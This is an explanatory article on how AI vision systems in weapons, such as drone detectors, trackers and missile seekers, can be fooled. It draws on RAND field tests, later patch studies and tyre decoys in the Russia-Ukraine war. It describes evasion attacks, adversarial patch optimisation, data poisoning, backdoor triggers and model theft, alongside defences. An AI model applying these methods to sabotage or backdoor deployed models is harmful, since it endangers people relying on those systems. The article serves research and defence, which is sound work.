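# How AI weapons can be deceived and sabotaged in ways military planners are not used to

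## What an AI weapon is made of and how it can be attacked

An AI weapon is a weapon, or a system that finds or selects a weapon's targets, that uses a learned model. A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Armed forces use such models to pick out vehicles in drone footage, to tell a helicopter from a cruise missile by its sound, and to steer drones through the last stretch of a flight. An opponent can make the models fail with something as simple as a painted pattern or a few doctored training pictures. The study of such attacks is called adversarial machine learning, and most of its vocabulary comes from civilian work on image recognition, spam filters and malware detection.

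### From the camera to the decision

In a small drone used to find vehicles, the first part is a sensor, usually a colour camera, sometimes with an infrared camera for the night. Many times a second, the sensor produces a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel. These numbers go to a learned model called a detector. For each object it finds in the image, the detector outputs a box around the object, a name such as "tank" or "truck", and a score for how well the pixels in the box match that name.

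*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes modules, usually smaller than a bar of soap, that manufacturers attach to drones, ground vehicles and gun turrets. Each consists of a chip with embedded software and sometimes a camera. One Ukrainian company makes such a module for roughly $70, according to the Kyiv Independent. The range at which the software recognises a target has grown from 300 metres to about one kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in the best conditions.

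A drone with two cameras also needs sensor fusion, which combines the output of several kinds of sensor into one judgement. *Early versus Late RGB-Infrared Fusion for Counter-UAV Detection* (2026) compares two methods. In early fusion, the software aligns the colour and infrared images and merges them into one input for a single detector. In late fusion, each camera has its own detector, and the software merges their detections afterwards. To hide a vehicle from a late-fusion system, an attacker must fool both detectors if a sighting by either camera is enough, but only one if both must agree.

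The merged result passes to a decision rule. Suppose the rule reports every object labeled "tank" with a score above 0.7. An attacker can then hide a tank by lowering its score from 0.75 to 0.65, even if the detector still labels it "tank".

Human approval comes last. CSIS found that in Ukraine people still made the engagement decisions and could override the automatic functions. The timing of that approval varies. In what Ukrainian crews call last-mile targeting, the pilot selects an object on the screen while the video link still works. Once jamming cuts the link, the drone keeps heading for that object and nobody can correct an error.

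The philosopher David Danks argued in IEEE Spectrum that keeping a person in the decision chain protects well against crafted inputs, because tricks that work on models generally don't fool people. An intelligence officer would not mistake a turtle for a rifle, for example. This protection requires the person to see the image. If software has already sifted the data, a commander may see only its conclusions, and some sensors do not keep the original image. Requiring human approval also helps only with false alarms, since a tank that the detector misses produces no request for approval. The Ukrainian system VEZHA streams drone video to analysts and uses AI to rank the feeds by how much is happening in them, placing those over relatively empty fields lower. If the model overlooks a vehicle, it could therefore rank the feed lower, making analysts less likely to spot the vehicle themselves.

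### How engineers make the detector

Engineers build a detector from labelled images, not from a written description of what a tank looks like. They collect the images, and people draw a box around each vehicle and name it. During training, a computer repeatedly runs the model on a labelled image, measures how far the output is from the label, and slightly adjusts all the model's fitted numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. The finished detector consists of the weights and a fixed procedure for multiplying and adding them.

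According to CSIS, the Avengers team in Ukraine's Ministry of Defence began in 2022 by training models on footage from fixed cameras along major roads. Those models became much less useful when Russian forces withdrew from the north, so the team turned to drone footage, in which angles, resolutions and object sizes vary. Labelling the footage took so much work that volunteers and private companies had to help, following common written standards. This work produced a large "universal military data set", which vetted manufacturers can use to train their own models inside a protected environment.

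To measure accuracy, the team keeps a validation set that shares no content with the training data. For a given tank, it includes other paint colours, camouflage, bushes and anti-drone nets. The team found that several small models, each for one kind of footage, did better than a single large one. Small models also suit cheap chips. Many Ukrainian developers start from open-source vision models and retrain them as conditions change. A detector on a Ukrainian drone may therefore depend on public software, footage from the front and labels made by volunteers, and someone could tamper with any of these.

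### What planners already prepare for

Military staffs have long experience with camouflage, which hides a vehicle or breaks up its outline, and with decoys, which imitate one. Before D-Day the Allies placed inflatable tanks across the Channel from Calais, and German reconnaissance took them for an invasion force. *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (Comiter, 2019) uses the episode to explain attacks on learned models, although a few stray marks may be enough to fool a model, while the balloons had to look like tanks to a person. CSIS reports that recognition software helps against decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but this is little evidence of how the software would handle patterns made to deceive models.

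Planners also expect jamming, which drowns out radio links and satellite navigation, and false satellite-navigation signals, which make a receiver compute the wrong position. The German company Quantum Systems, for example, equips its Vector drones to navigate optically and to switch frequencies when an opponent jams one. Ukrainian firms encrypt the software on board to protect it from espionage, since an enemy can copy captured hardware within weeks. Defenders routinely deal with intrusion through software bugs by finding the programmer's mistake and patching it. Comiter points out that attacks on learned models don't depend on such a mistake. They also don't require breaking into the target system.

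### Where the attacks enter

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks first by whether they happen during training or after deployment.

An evasion attack targets a finished model through its inputs, without changing the model. In the drone, the attack enters through the sensor. The attacker presents an adversarial input, crafted to make the model give a wrong answer. On a computer, this can be an image with slightly altered pixels. In the field, the attacker controls only the scene and has to print or paint an adversarial patch, like those that the American research institute RAND tested in a desert. Detectors are harder to fool than models that give one name to a whole image, because the pattern has to work in many candidate boxes of different sizes and under changes of distance,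 angle and light. Danks argues that this difficulty should not reassure anyone, because armies like to send machines where it is too dangerous to send soldiers, and the opponent there has the most control over the surroundings and a strong incentive to make the effort.

Attackers poison a model by corrupting its training data at the stage where engineers collect and label footage. Crude poisoning lowers overall accuracy, and developers usually notice it in their test figures. Targeted poisoning changes the output for a few chosen cases and is much harder to catch. In what Vassilev and colleagues call clean-label poisoning, the attacker supplies only the examples, and someone else labels them correctly. A detector that engineers retrain on battlefield footage is vulnerable to this in principle, because the enemy decides what to place in front of the camera. Several documented attacks, including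 a campaign against Gmail's spam filter, relied on models that their owners kept updating with fresh data. A supplier or an intruder with access to the model can also alter its weights directly.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears. In the first demonstration, in 2017, researchers added a small patch to some of the training images and changed those images' labels to a class they chose. The trained model then assigned any image with the patch to that class. An attacker plants the backdoor during training, and someone then activates it by bringing the trigger into the sensor's view. Later experiments on face recognition used sunglasses and earrings as triggers. Testing on a validation set is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because the model can behave normally on images without the trigger. The US research programme TrojAI therefore looked for ways to detect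 backdoors in finished models.

In model theft, or model extraction, an attacker tries to obtain the model's weights or build a working imitation of them. The attacker can send the model many inputs and train a copy on the answers, or read information from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. An attacker who captures a drone can get the weights more directly if the encryption fails. Theft targets the finished detector in the chain but doesn't change it, so the weapon keeps working as before. Theft is useful to an opponent as preparation for evasion.

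### Why small crafted changes add up

Researchers fooled the linear classifiers in spam filters in 2004. Nine years later, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that hardly perceptible changes to a picture could make deep image networks misclassify it, and named the altered pictures "adversarial examples". *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave the best-known explanation, which needs nothing more complicated than a weighted sum.

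Let x be the list of pixel values in an image, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and let w be a list of weights, one for each pixel. A linear model computes the score

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and reports a vehicle if the score is above zero. An attacker who wants to raise the score adds a small amount ε to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every pixel with a negative one. Each change pushes the score the same way, so the total shift is

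ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

To hide a vehicle, the attacker reverses all the signs. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs. If the average |w| is 0.01 and ε = 0.01, the score falls by 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 1.0. A vehicle's score of 0.6 then drops to −0.4 and the system no longer reports it, although no pixel has changed by more than one per cent of the range from black to white.

Tiny changes to each pixel can add up to a large shift in the score because there are so many inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues write the shift as εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs, so it grows with n even though no pixel changes by more than ε. Random noise shifts the score far less because its effects mostly cancel out. If every weight in the example has size 0.01 and each pixel goes up or down by ε at random, the score typically moves by about 0.01, a hundredth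 of the crafted shift. Szegedy and colleagues found a similar difference with handwritten digits. Noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable still left 51% of them correctly classified, while crafted changes about one sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

Deep networks consist of many layers of weighted sums with a simple bend between them; a common kind of bend passes positive values on and replaces negative ones with zero. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers favour such parts because they make training easy, and that the networks therefore behave almost linearly in the neighbourhood of any one image. The gradient takes the place of the weights. It lists, for each pixel, how fast the model's error grows as that pixel gets brighter, and the attack is

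change = ε × sign(gradient of the error with respect to the image).

The attack uses the same calculation as training, but it adjusts the image to increase the error instead of adjusting the weights to reduce it. With a change of up to ε = 0.25 per pixel on handwritten digits, one deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People can easily see a change of that size but can still read the digits. In a demonstration on a photograph, an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, changed how a much larger network classified the image.

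However, the linear account is too simple. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how networks behave along the path from an image to its attacked version. It found marked bends even within small changes, and more of them in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. It concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear account. This undermines the claim that near-linearity causes the vulnerability, but the attack still works because it only needs a direction in which the error rises, even if the rise is uneven. Stronger methods recompute the gradient after each of many small steps.

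Another possible explanation is that part of the crafted change is a faint picture of the wrong class. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the crafted changes from several networks and found shapes that people can recognise, in one case a frog, though it did not rule out other causes. The two explanations are compatible. The sum explains how invisible changes can have a large effect, and shared features would help to explain why the same changes fool different models. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that a single small pattern can fool a network on most natural images. An attacker with such a pattern would not have to compute a new one for every picture.

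### Attacking a model without having it

An attacker needs the model's weights to compute the gradient. An attack is called white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the target model and black-box if the attacker has none. Many real situations fall in between. For example, an opponent may know which open-source model a drone's detector was built from but not know its weights after retraining.

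Black-box attackers sometimes send the target trial inputs and observe its outputs. Recent methods typically need fewer than a thousand inputs, but few armies will give an enemy that opportunity. An attacker can instead train a substitute model, craft inputs that fool it, and use them on the real target. When an attack built on one model succeeds against another, this is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues tested transfer among six small digit classifiers. Inputs that fooled one classifier every time caused error rates of 2% to 87% in the others, depending on the pair. Transfer also worked between networks whose training sets shared no images. Keeping a detector's weights secret therefore does not make it safe, but an attacker who has never tested inputs on the real detector cannot count on success.

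Adding a second kind of sensor does not guarantee protection either. Vassilev and colleagues cite some work in which models with several kinds of input are somewhat more resilient, and other work in which attackers target all the inputs at once. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) presents an attack on detectors that combine visible and infrared images. The attack exploits misalignment between the two kinds of image at the level of single objects.

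### Training on attacked inputs

The best-established defence is adversarial training, in which engineers attack their own model while training it and add the attacked images to the training data with the correct labels. For the digit network of Goodfellow and colleagues, this cut the error rate on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Adding random noise to the training images instead made little difference, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% in two trials, as would be expected if the effects of random changes tend to cancel out.

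Adversarial training takes extra computing time and usually reduces accuracy on ordinary images, and how well it protects a network depends on which attacks the engineers thought to include. Other defences have a poor record. One group of researchers circumvented 13 of them by designing a new attack for each. Even after adversarial training, the digit network's average confidence was 81.4% when it misclassified an attacked image, so a decision rule with a threshold like the 0.7 in the drone example would let many of those errors through.

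## RAND's desert test of printed patterns against overhead detectors

RAND tested whether adversarial patches still work when printed and used outdoors. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, fixed printed patches to a Jeep in the Californian desert and filmed it from a drone. The patches had sharply lowered the detectors' scores in computer tests but failed in the desert. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, also examined radar images and intercepted speech, and concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to US military systems than academic research implies.

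### Optimising a patch

The gradient attack on a whole image changes every pixel slightly. A patch covers only one region, but the attacker may change the pixels inside it by any amount. Hartnett and colleagues used a method that Lee and Kolter had published in 2019. The attacker chooses a size and position for the patch, pastes it into an image, uses the gradient to change the pixels inside the patch so that the detector's error rises, and starts again with another image. Each round follows the rule

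p ← clip(p + η × gradient of L(A(x, p, t), y) with respect to p).

Here p is the patch, x is an image, and A(x, p, t) is the image with the patch pasted in after a random transformation t. L is the detector's error, and η is the step size. The reference answer y is the detector's own output on the image without the patch, so the attacker needs no labelled images. The clip operation moves any pixel value outside the normal image range to the nearest permitted value, which matters for printing the patch.

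The transformation t randomly rotates, scales and shifts the patch and changes its brightness. A drone climbs, a vehicle turns and clouds cover the sun, so the patch never looks to the camera exactly as it did during optimisation. Suppose one pattern adds 10 to the detector's error at one size and nothing at four others, while a second pattern adds 4 at all five. An attacker who optimises only at the first size will choose the first pattern. An attacker who varies the size at random will end up with the second, because it adds an average of 4 across the five sizes and the first adds only 2. The resulting pattern has a weaker effect under the best conditions.

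### The Jeep in Kern County

The test site was a property in Kern County with cabins, a garage, loose rubble and Joshua trees. A hired drone photographer filmed a Jeep Wrangler driving around, with and without patches in the scene. This produced 22 video sequences, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres), though in some the drone climbed, descended or swooped towards the Jeep. Bright sun caused glare on the bodywork, the wheels threw up dust, and trees sometimes hid part of the vehicle.

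The team attacked four versions of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector. One had learned only from ordinary photographs. The team had trained the other three further, one on satellite images with 60 kinds of object, one on pictures of cars taken from aircraft, and one on footage of a Humvee in the desert from a low-flying drone. For each version they made two patches, one 160 by 160 pixels and the other 320 by 320. They scored the digital attack by the detector's mean average precision, which has a perfect score of 1 and combines how many objects the detector finds, how many of its boxes are false and how well the boxes fit.

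| Further training on | No patch | Large random pattern | Small optimised patch | Large optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Cars seen from aircraft | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Humvee seen from a drone | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

The version without further training scored 0.00 even on clean images, so its results can't be used to judge the attack. The satellite version performed poorly even before the attack. The other two give the clearest evidence, because a random pattern of the same size reduced their performance much less than the optimised one did. Yet the Humvee detector's average recall, which reflects the share of vehicles it finds, fell only from 0.77 to 0.73 under the large patch. This suggests that the patch mostly added false detections around the true one and seldom hid the vehicle. Example images from the satellite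 version show many false boxes in and around the patch, and in some the detector also misses real objects.

For the main physical test, Hartnett and colleagues printed two patches on matte paper four feet square. They also tried smaller sheets and fabric. They attached patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route, then ran all four detectors on the footage. They called the physical attacks "entirely ineffective" and could not find one frame in which a patch worked as intended. The roof patch produced no false boxes, and the detectors still marked the Jeep.

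Zhang and colleagues describe the effect slightly differently, reporting that the patches did disturb the detectors when the drone flew below about 100 feet. At those heights, a detector might mark the Jeep as two separate objects. Both accounts can be true, since marking one Jeep twice neither hides it nor produces the many false detections that were intended. The detector would still have alerted an analyst to the vehicle.

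### Why the prints failed

The team first checked for its own mistakes. Close-up phone photographs of the printed patches produced false detections, while a photograph of a white wall did not. Patches pasted digitally into the desert images also produced them. But a phone photograph of the Jeep with several patches on it produced no false detections on the patches. The patterns and the desert scenery were therefore not enough to explain the failure, and Hartnett and colleagues suspected differences in lighting and, above all, scale.

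One pixel in the satellite images covers 0.3 metres, so a patch 160 pixels wide corresponds to a square 48 metres wide. The printed version was 1.2 metres wide, about a fortieth of that. Its scale in the camera image also changed whenever the drone moved. In one digital example, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its size, or resizing the image around it by the same factor, removed the effect completely.

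Optimising over random transformations should have helped with this problem, but the team did this for only one patch. They randomly varied the size of the small satellite patch between half and double, and saw no noticeable improvement. They did not vary rotation or brightness for any patch. The test therefore shows more about a simplified version of the Lee and Kolter attack than about the attack as published.

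Hartnett and colleagues also admit that they tried one kind of attack and a narrow range of prints, judged some results by eye, and trained each detector for one to eight hours on a graphics processor. None of the detectors was state of the art or built for the site, but they argue that many real users will also have to adapt a general detector with modest data. They do not rule out that some physical attack could work against an overhead detector. Their attack suits decoys better than camouflage, because a patch that draws false boxes onto a vehicle's roof marks the vehicle's location even if it suppresses the correct box.

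Zhang and colleagues extrapolated from the same footage to surveillance aircraft at much greater distances. They estimate that an attacker would have to print or paint patterns at least as large as a football field, which rules out moving vehicles. They add that a detector fooled by a patch in 99% of frames would still identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds in video of 30 frames a second. This calculation treats each frame as an independent trial, but neighbouring frames look almost alike. The successes and failures would therefore come in runs, and the vehicle could stay hidden for much longer than 3.3 seconds at a time.

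### What the attacker needs to know

Most of these attacks assume that the opponent has the detector's weights. Zhang and colleagues measured how much this knowledge helps in a separate experiment with a small image classifier and CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes such as dogs, trucks and ships. The classifier identified 73% of clean pictures correctly. The team attacked it with the gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, reducing the attacker's knowledge step by step. An attacker without the weights had to train a substitute classifier and rely on attacks built against it transferring to the original.

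| What the attacker has | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The weights | 8% |
| The training data and the network's design | 10% |
| The training data, but not the design | 16% |
| The design, but not the training data | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

Complete secrecy raised the classifier's accuracy under attack by only ten percentage points, from 8% to 18%, which was still too low to be useful. Random guessing would score 10%. Keeping only the weights secret raised accuracy by two points. When the researchers blurred the attacker's training pictures to imitate a different camera, accuracy under attack rose to 20%.

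These figures probably overstate how easily attacks transfer in the field. The attacker could alter every pixel digitally, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the pictures were so uniform that any substitute classifier would closely resemble the target. Attacks transferred far less evenly between the digit classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues tested. Zhang and colleagues still advise the Pentagon to protect weights and training data, because an opponent without them must spend time and money collecting and labeling images.

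Two other defences also had drawbacks. The first was to divide the training data among several models, so that a defender could replace the one in service if its weights leaked. But three models each trained on a third of the data scored only 10–12% under an attack by someone with no knowledge of them, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all of it. The second was to shuffle the pixels of each picture in a way an attacker would find hard to copy. This weakened the attacks considerably but reduced the classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures by 20%.

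### Radar images and intercepted speech

The RAND report's scenario is a search for one valuable enemy asset using cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications. The imaging radar, called synthetic aperture radar, combines the echoes that a moving sensor collects along its path into one sharp picture, and it works at night and through vegetation. A printed pattern doesn't affect this radar, so an opponent must change the echoes to fool it.

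Zhang and colleagues simulated corner reflectors, which are three-sided metal objects that send radar pulses back to the sensor. A reflector one foot wide can appear on radar as an object of 500 square metres. The team trained a detector to find and identify ten types of military vehicle in radar images, and it achieved a mean average precision of 57%. Placing reflectors on the centres of the vehicles lowered the score to 32%, while scattering them at random had no effect. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors raised the score back to 56%.

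The researchers consider reflectors a poor way to hide a vehicle because the bright spots attract attention and a defender who notices the trick can retrain the detector. Nobody tested whether the retrained detector would also cope with larger reflectors or other arrangements. An opponent with a radio transmitter might be able to insert false information into the radar image, but this would deceive human analysts as well. The team therefore concludes that, digital attacks aside, learned models add no weakness that an opponent would exploit in practice.

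For intercepted communications, the team tested software that identifies speakers. It recognised the voice in 82% of Mandarin recordings on average. A crafted, barely audible disturbance reduced accuracy to 70%, while ordinary static reduced it to 56%. Lowering the sampling rate by 10%, which a listener would not notice, reduced it to 32%. Turning down the volume had the least effect, reducing it to 75%. A sender could add static, lower the sampling rate or turn down the volume without knowing anything about the model.

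This is RAND's best evidence that cheaper methods do as well as crafted attacks, but the comparison is biased towards the cheaper methods. The crafted attack, by Carlini and Wagner, was designed to fool software that turns speech into text, and it succeeded every time against that software in digital tests. In one of the team's recordings, a person still heard "we plan on retreating" while the software transcribed "continue forward". The disturbance was lost when the recording was played into a microphone and sent by radio. FAKEBOB, a newer attack designed for speaker recognition, succeeded in 70–100% of tests over the air, though in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker beside the microphone. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat speech as the area where crafted attacks are closest to practical use.

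The case against patches rests more on argument than on testing. Hartnett and colleagues point out that someone who wants to defeat a stop-sign detector can put a bag over the sign, and that an army can use nets or decoys. They did not test either against their detectors. The RAND report also covers only attempts to hide things and leaves out false targets, although crews in the Russia-Ukraine war have used decoys as false targets.

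### Adding sensors

Zhang and colleagues recommend sensor fusion because a printed patch that deceives a camera will not deceive a radar or a radio receiver. How much fusion helps depends on the rule that combines the sensors. Suppose a camera has a 0.9 chance of detecting a missile launcher, a radar has a 0.8 chance, and a receiver has a 0.5 chance of picking up the launcher's radio signals. A patch cuts the camera's chance to 0.2.

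If any one detection is enough, the launcher escapes only when all three sensors miss it. Without the patch, the chance of detection is

1 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.99,

and with it

1 − 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.92.

A commander who wants fewer false alarms may require two of the three sensors to agree. The chance of detection is then the sum of four cases: all three sensors detect the launcher, or exactly one of the camera, radar and receiver misses it. If the receiver, radar and camera are the missing sensor in turn, the sum without the patch is

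0.36 + 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.85,

and with the patch it is

0.08 + 0.08 + 0.02 + 0.32 = 0.50.

The same patch lowers the chance of detection by 7 percentage points under the first rule and 35 under the second. But the first rule also produces more false alarms. If each sensor raises a false alarm in 5% of empty scenes, the first rule produces one in about 14% of them and the second in 0.7%.

All these figures assume that the sensors succeed or fail independently. But a hill or a garage roof can hide the launcher from both camera and radar, and the enemy can act against several sensors at once. If the launcher's crew stops transmitting while the patch is in place, the chance of detection falls to 0.84 under the first rule and 0.16 under the second. The SABER programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, includes work on combined attacks in the field.

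Sensors can fail together without any attacker. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, although the car had cameras, radar and laser sensors. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, the software changed its classification of her at least six times, each time discarding the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. According to Zhang and colleagues, two of the three sensor systems failed to recognise her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. An object that is unusual for one learned model may be unusual for the others.

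The RAND researchers recommend that fusion software keep a continuous record of each object and match every new detection to it, even if the object's label changes. This would help against a patch that works only in some frames or at some distances. They also suggest resizing each image several times and combining the detections, since a patch made for one size is unlikely to work at every size. An attacker could weaken this defence by optimising the patch for many sizes, though that would probably make the patch less effective.

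### Spotting the patch

A defender can also search for the patch itself, and a patch that software easily detects gives away the vehicle it is meant to hide. In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) took ten patches that earlier researchers had designed to hide people or aircraft, pasted them into satellite images, and trained a detector to find them. The detector reached an F1 score of 0.999 on 1,029 test images, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms.

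Van Etten then designed 24 new patches, some partly transparent, to hide cars, vans, trucks and buses in drone images. They lowered the vehicle detector's average F1 score from 0.55 to 0.38. A second detector, trained on ten of the 24 patches, found the patches with an average F1 score of 0.68, which was 24% higher than the vehicle detector's score when the vehicles had no patches. Large, opaque patches hid vehicles best but were also the easiest to detect.

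Two black-and-white patches were exceptions. The patch detector scored only 0.13 and 0.12 on them, while they reduced the vehicle detector's score to 0.25 and 0.38. Van Etten suspects they looked too different from the ten patches in the training set. The defence therefore depends on training on similar patches, and an attacker can look for a style the defender has not collected. These tests were all digital, so the patches had perfect colours and no dust.

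### Printed patches since RAND's test

Other teams reached a different result at lower heights. Du and colleagues, also in 2022, put printed patches on and around cars and reported that the attack carried over to images taken from above. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report tests from about 40 metres and from a drone at about 60 metres. Their roof patch measured 1.2 by 0.84 metres, smaller than RAND's. However, Woo and Lee credit the table of physical results to Du and colleagues, so the measurements may not be new.

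The patch was designed to hide objects from the detector. The optimisation pushed down the highest score the detector gave to any object in the image, and penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. It also varied size, rotation, brightness and contrast, which RAND had mostly left out. In a side street seen from 40 metres, roof patches cut the detector's average score to between 20% and 34% of its normal value. In a car park seen from 60 metres, the three results were 21%, 51% and 75%. A car that normally scores 0.95 would drop to 0.32 at 34%. At 75% it would still score 0.71, just enough to pass the 0.7 threshold in the earlier drone example.

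Part of this reduction may come from simply covering the roof. The physical test compared patched cars with bare ones, not with cars carrying a random print. Woo and Lee did test random patterns digitally, where a random pattern on the roof cut mean average precision from 56% to 20% and the optimised patch cut it to 6%. Strips laid around the car reduced the detector's scores most in the digital test, but the roof patch generally worked better in real images, probably because it moves with the car and cannot slip out of position.

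The most recent test was inconclusive. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to find out what their printer could produce, then optimised their decals using only those colours. They also removed detail too fine for the camera. In one of their settings a pixel covers 5.6 centimetres on the ground, so a decal two metres wide is only about 36 pixels across. In simulation, no detector's failure rate rose by more than 2.6 percentage points above the rate for an ordinary object of the same size. Models that label each pixel of an image were sometimes more vulnerable. With real printed decals the team found no effect, but their data are consistent with a success rate of up to 13.3%, so the test could not rule out the 12.1% predicted in simulation.

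Patterns that an army could easily apply tend to work less well. *Texture- and Shape-Based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues, 2024), a study by Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army Research Laboratory, compared camouflage for whole vehicles in simulated images. In the more realistic of two simulators, an unrestricted pattern hid about 70% of the vehicles that the detectors would otherwise have found, after subtracting those it made newly visible. A version in five fixed colours and coarse blocks, with the windows left clear, hid about 45%. Random blocks in five colours hid 20%, so optimising the pattern still helped. Changing the vehicle's shape raised the figure to 79%, but this took changes so large that the researchers considered them impractical.

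Scale is much less of an obstacle for an attacker who can alter the image after the camera has taken it. *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, a study by Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf at the Dutch research organisation TNO, tested an almost invisible overlay on footage of tanks, armoured vehicles and civilian cars. They optimised the overlay on vehicles at 1,500 metres and applied it at other distances between 1,000 and 4,500 metres. The median loss of detection precision was more than 95%. The attacker needs the detector's weights and access to the camera or its data stream. RAND set such attacks aside because an intruder with that access could do more destructive things. Van Lier and colleagues consider a successful intrusion unlikely, but think it could be severe because the operator would see a normal picture and have no reason to suspect the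 detector.

The 2022 field result still holds for the conditions that RAND tested. None of these later studies shows a vehicle-sized print working from 400 feet or higher, and the successful physical tests relied on full knowledge of the detector. RAND's broader conclusion, that adversarial examples are not a major threat to overhead imagery, is too strong for drones that fly at 40 to 60 metres. Both sides also tested old detectors. Faster R-CNN dates from 2015, and YOLOv3, which Woo and Lee attacked, dates from 2018, so neither result is much evidence of how a printed patch would fare against a detector an army would field today.

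## Tyres, decoys and target-recognising drones in the Russia-Ukraine war

Soldiers in the Russia-Ukraine war have used old tyres, white paint and other means cruder than RAND's printed patches to try to confuse machine vision. Photographs document these measures well, but their effect is much less certain, because public reports contain only expert opinion and claims by both sides, with no measurements of how a detector performed against them.

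### Tyres on parked bombers

From about August 2023, satellite images showed disused tyres on the wings and fuselages of Tu-95 bombers at Engels-2, a Russian air base about 300 miles from the Ukrainian border. Tyres also appeared on Tu-160 bombers and Su-34 strike aircraft. Some observers thought they were meant to shield the aircraft from small explosive drones. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* instead linked the tyres to missiles that recognise their targets by image.

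Ukraine had recently received Storm Shadow and SCALP-EG cruise missiles, which have infrared imaging seekers, and its own Neptune missile reportedly had one too. In the last stage of flight, such a seeker compares the scene with stored data on the target. Software can do this with fixed rules and a reference picture, so even if the tyres did mislead a missile, that would not necessarily be evidence about learned models.

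The best-known statement on the subject came from Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. In a panel discussion on 13 September 2024, published as CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, she said that once someone puts tyres on a plane's wings, "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treated this as official confirmation of Russia's purpose, and inserted "with the tires" in brackets into another of her sentences.

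The transcript supports a narrower claim. Moore called the tyres a "classic unclassified example" and mentioned neither Russia nor any particular weapon or test. She was arguing that the military retrained its models too slowly. Business Insider more cautiously reported her as saying that this kind of tactic can confuse weapons. Her remark is good evidence that tyres cause trouble for many vision models. It is still conjecture that Russia laid them out for this reason, or that they ever made a missile or drone miss.

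The tyres probably do little against some of Ukraine's long-range drones. CSIS describes one of these, the Lyutyi, which reportedly accounts for up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. It flies parts of its route autonomously, but an operator steers most of the final approach and can recognise a bomber with tyres on it.

### How a drone follows a target after jamming

VGI-9 is one of the most widely used Ukrainian targeting systems, according to drone manufacturers who spoke to CSIS. The pilot enters a PIN before the mission and flies the drone by video towards the target area, while the screen shows how badly jamming is affecting the link. If the signal fails on the way, a cruise mode holds the drone's altitude, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed zone. The pilot then looks for a target, confirms it by eye and switches on the lock, after which the software flies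 the drone. The pilot can still make small corrections if the link works.

Many Russian jammers cover only the 200–300 metres around a valuable object. The pilot can lock on to the object from outside that radius, and a drone flying at 20 metres a second then needs at most 15 seconds to fly through the jamming and reach it.

During those seconds, the software has to find the same object again in every new video frame. In a module by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, one algorithm follows the target's movement and another controls the flight, while a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline. The simplest kind of tracker needs no learned model. It copies a small rectangle of pixels around the chosen point, slides the copy over nearby positions in the next frame, and computes for each position the average difference

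D = (|T₁ − F₁| + |T₂ − F₂| + … + |Tₙ − Fₙ|) / n,

where T stands for the pixels of the copy and F for those of the new frame. The tracker moves to the position with the smallest D, takes a fresh copy there and repeats the procedure. Correlation trackers work in the same way but use a different formula for similarity.

Suppose a dark green truck with a brightness of 40, on a scale from 0 to 255, stands in a field with a brightness of 50. A cloud then darkens everything by 10. The truck now differs from the stored copy by 10, while the field matches it exactly, so the tracker jumps to the field. If the truck is instead half black, at 20, and half white, at 220, it still differs from its stored copy by 10 after the cloud arrives, but the field differs by an average of 100, so the tracker stays on the truck. Real trackers usually correct for overall brightness, but strong contrast still makes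 an object easier to follow.

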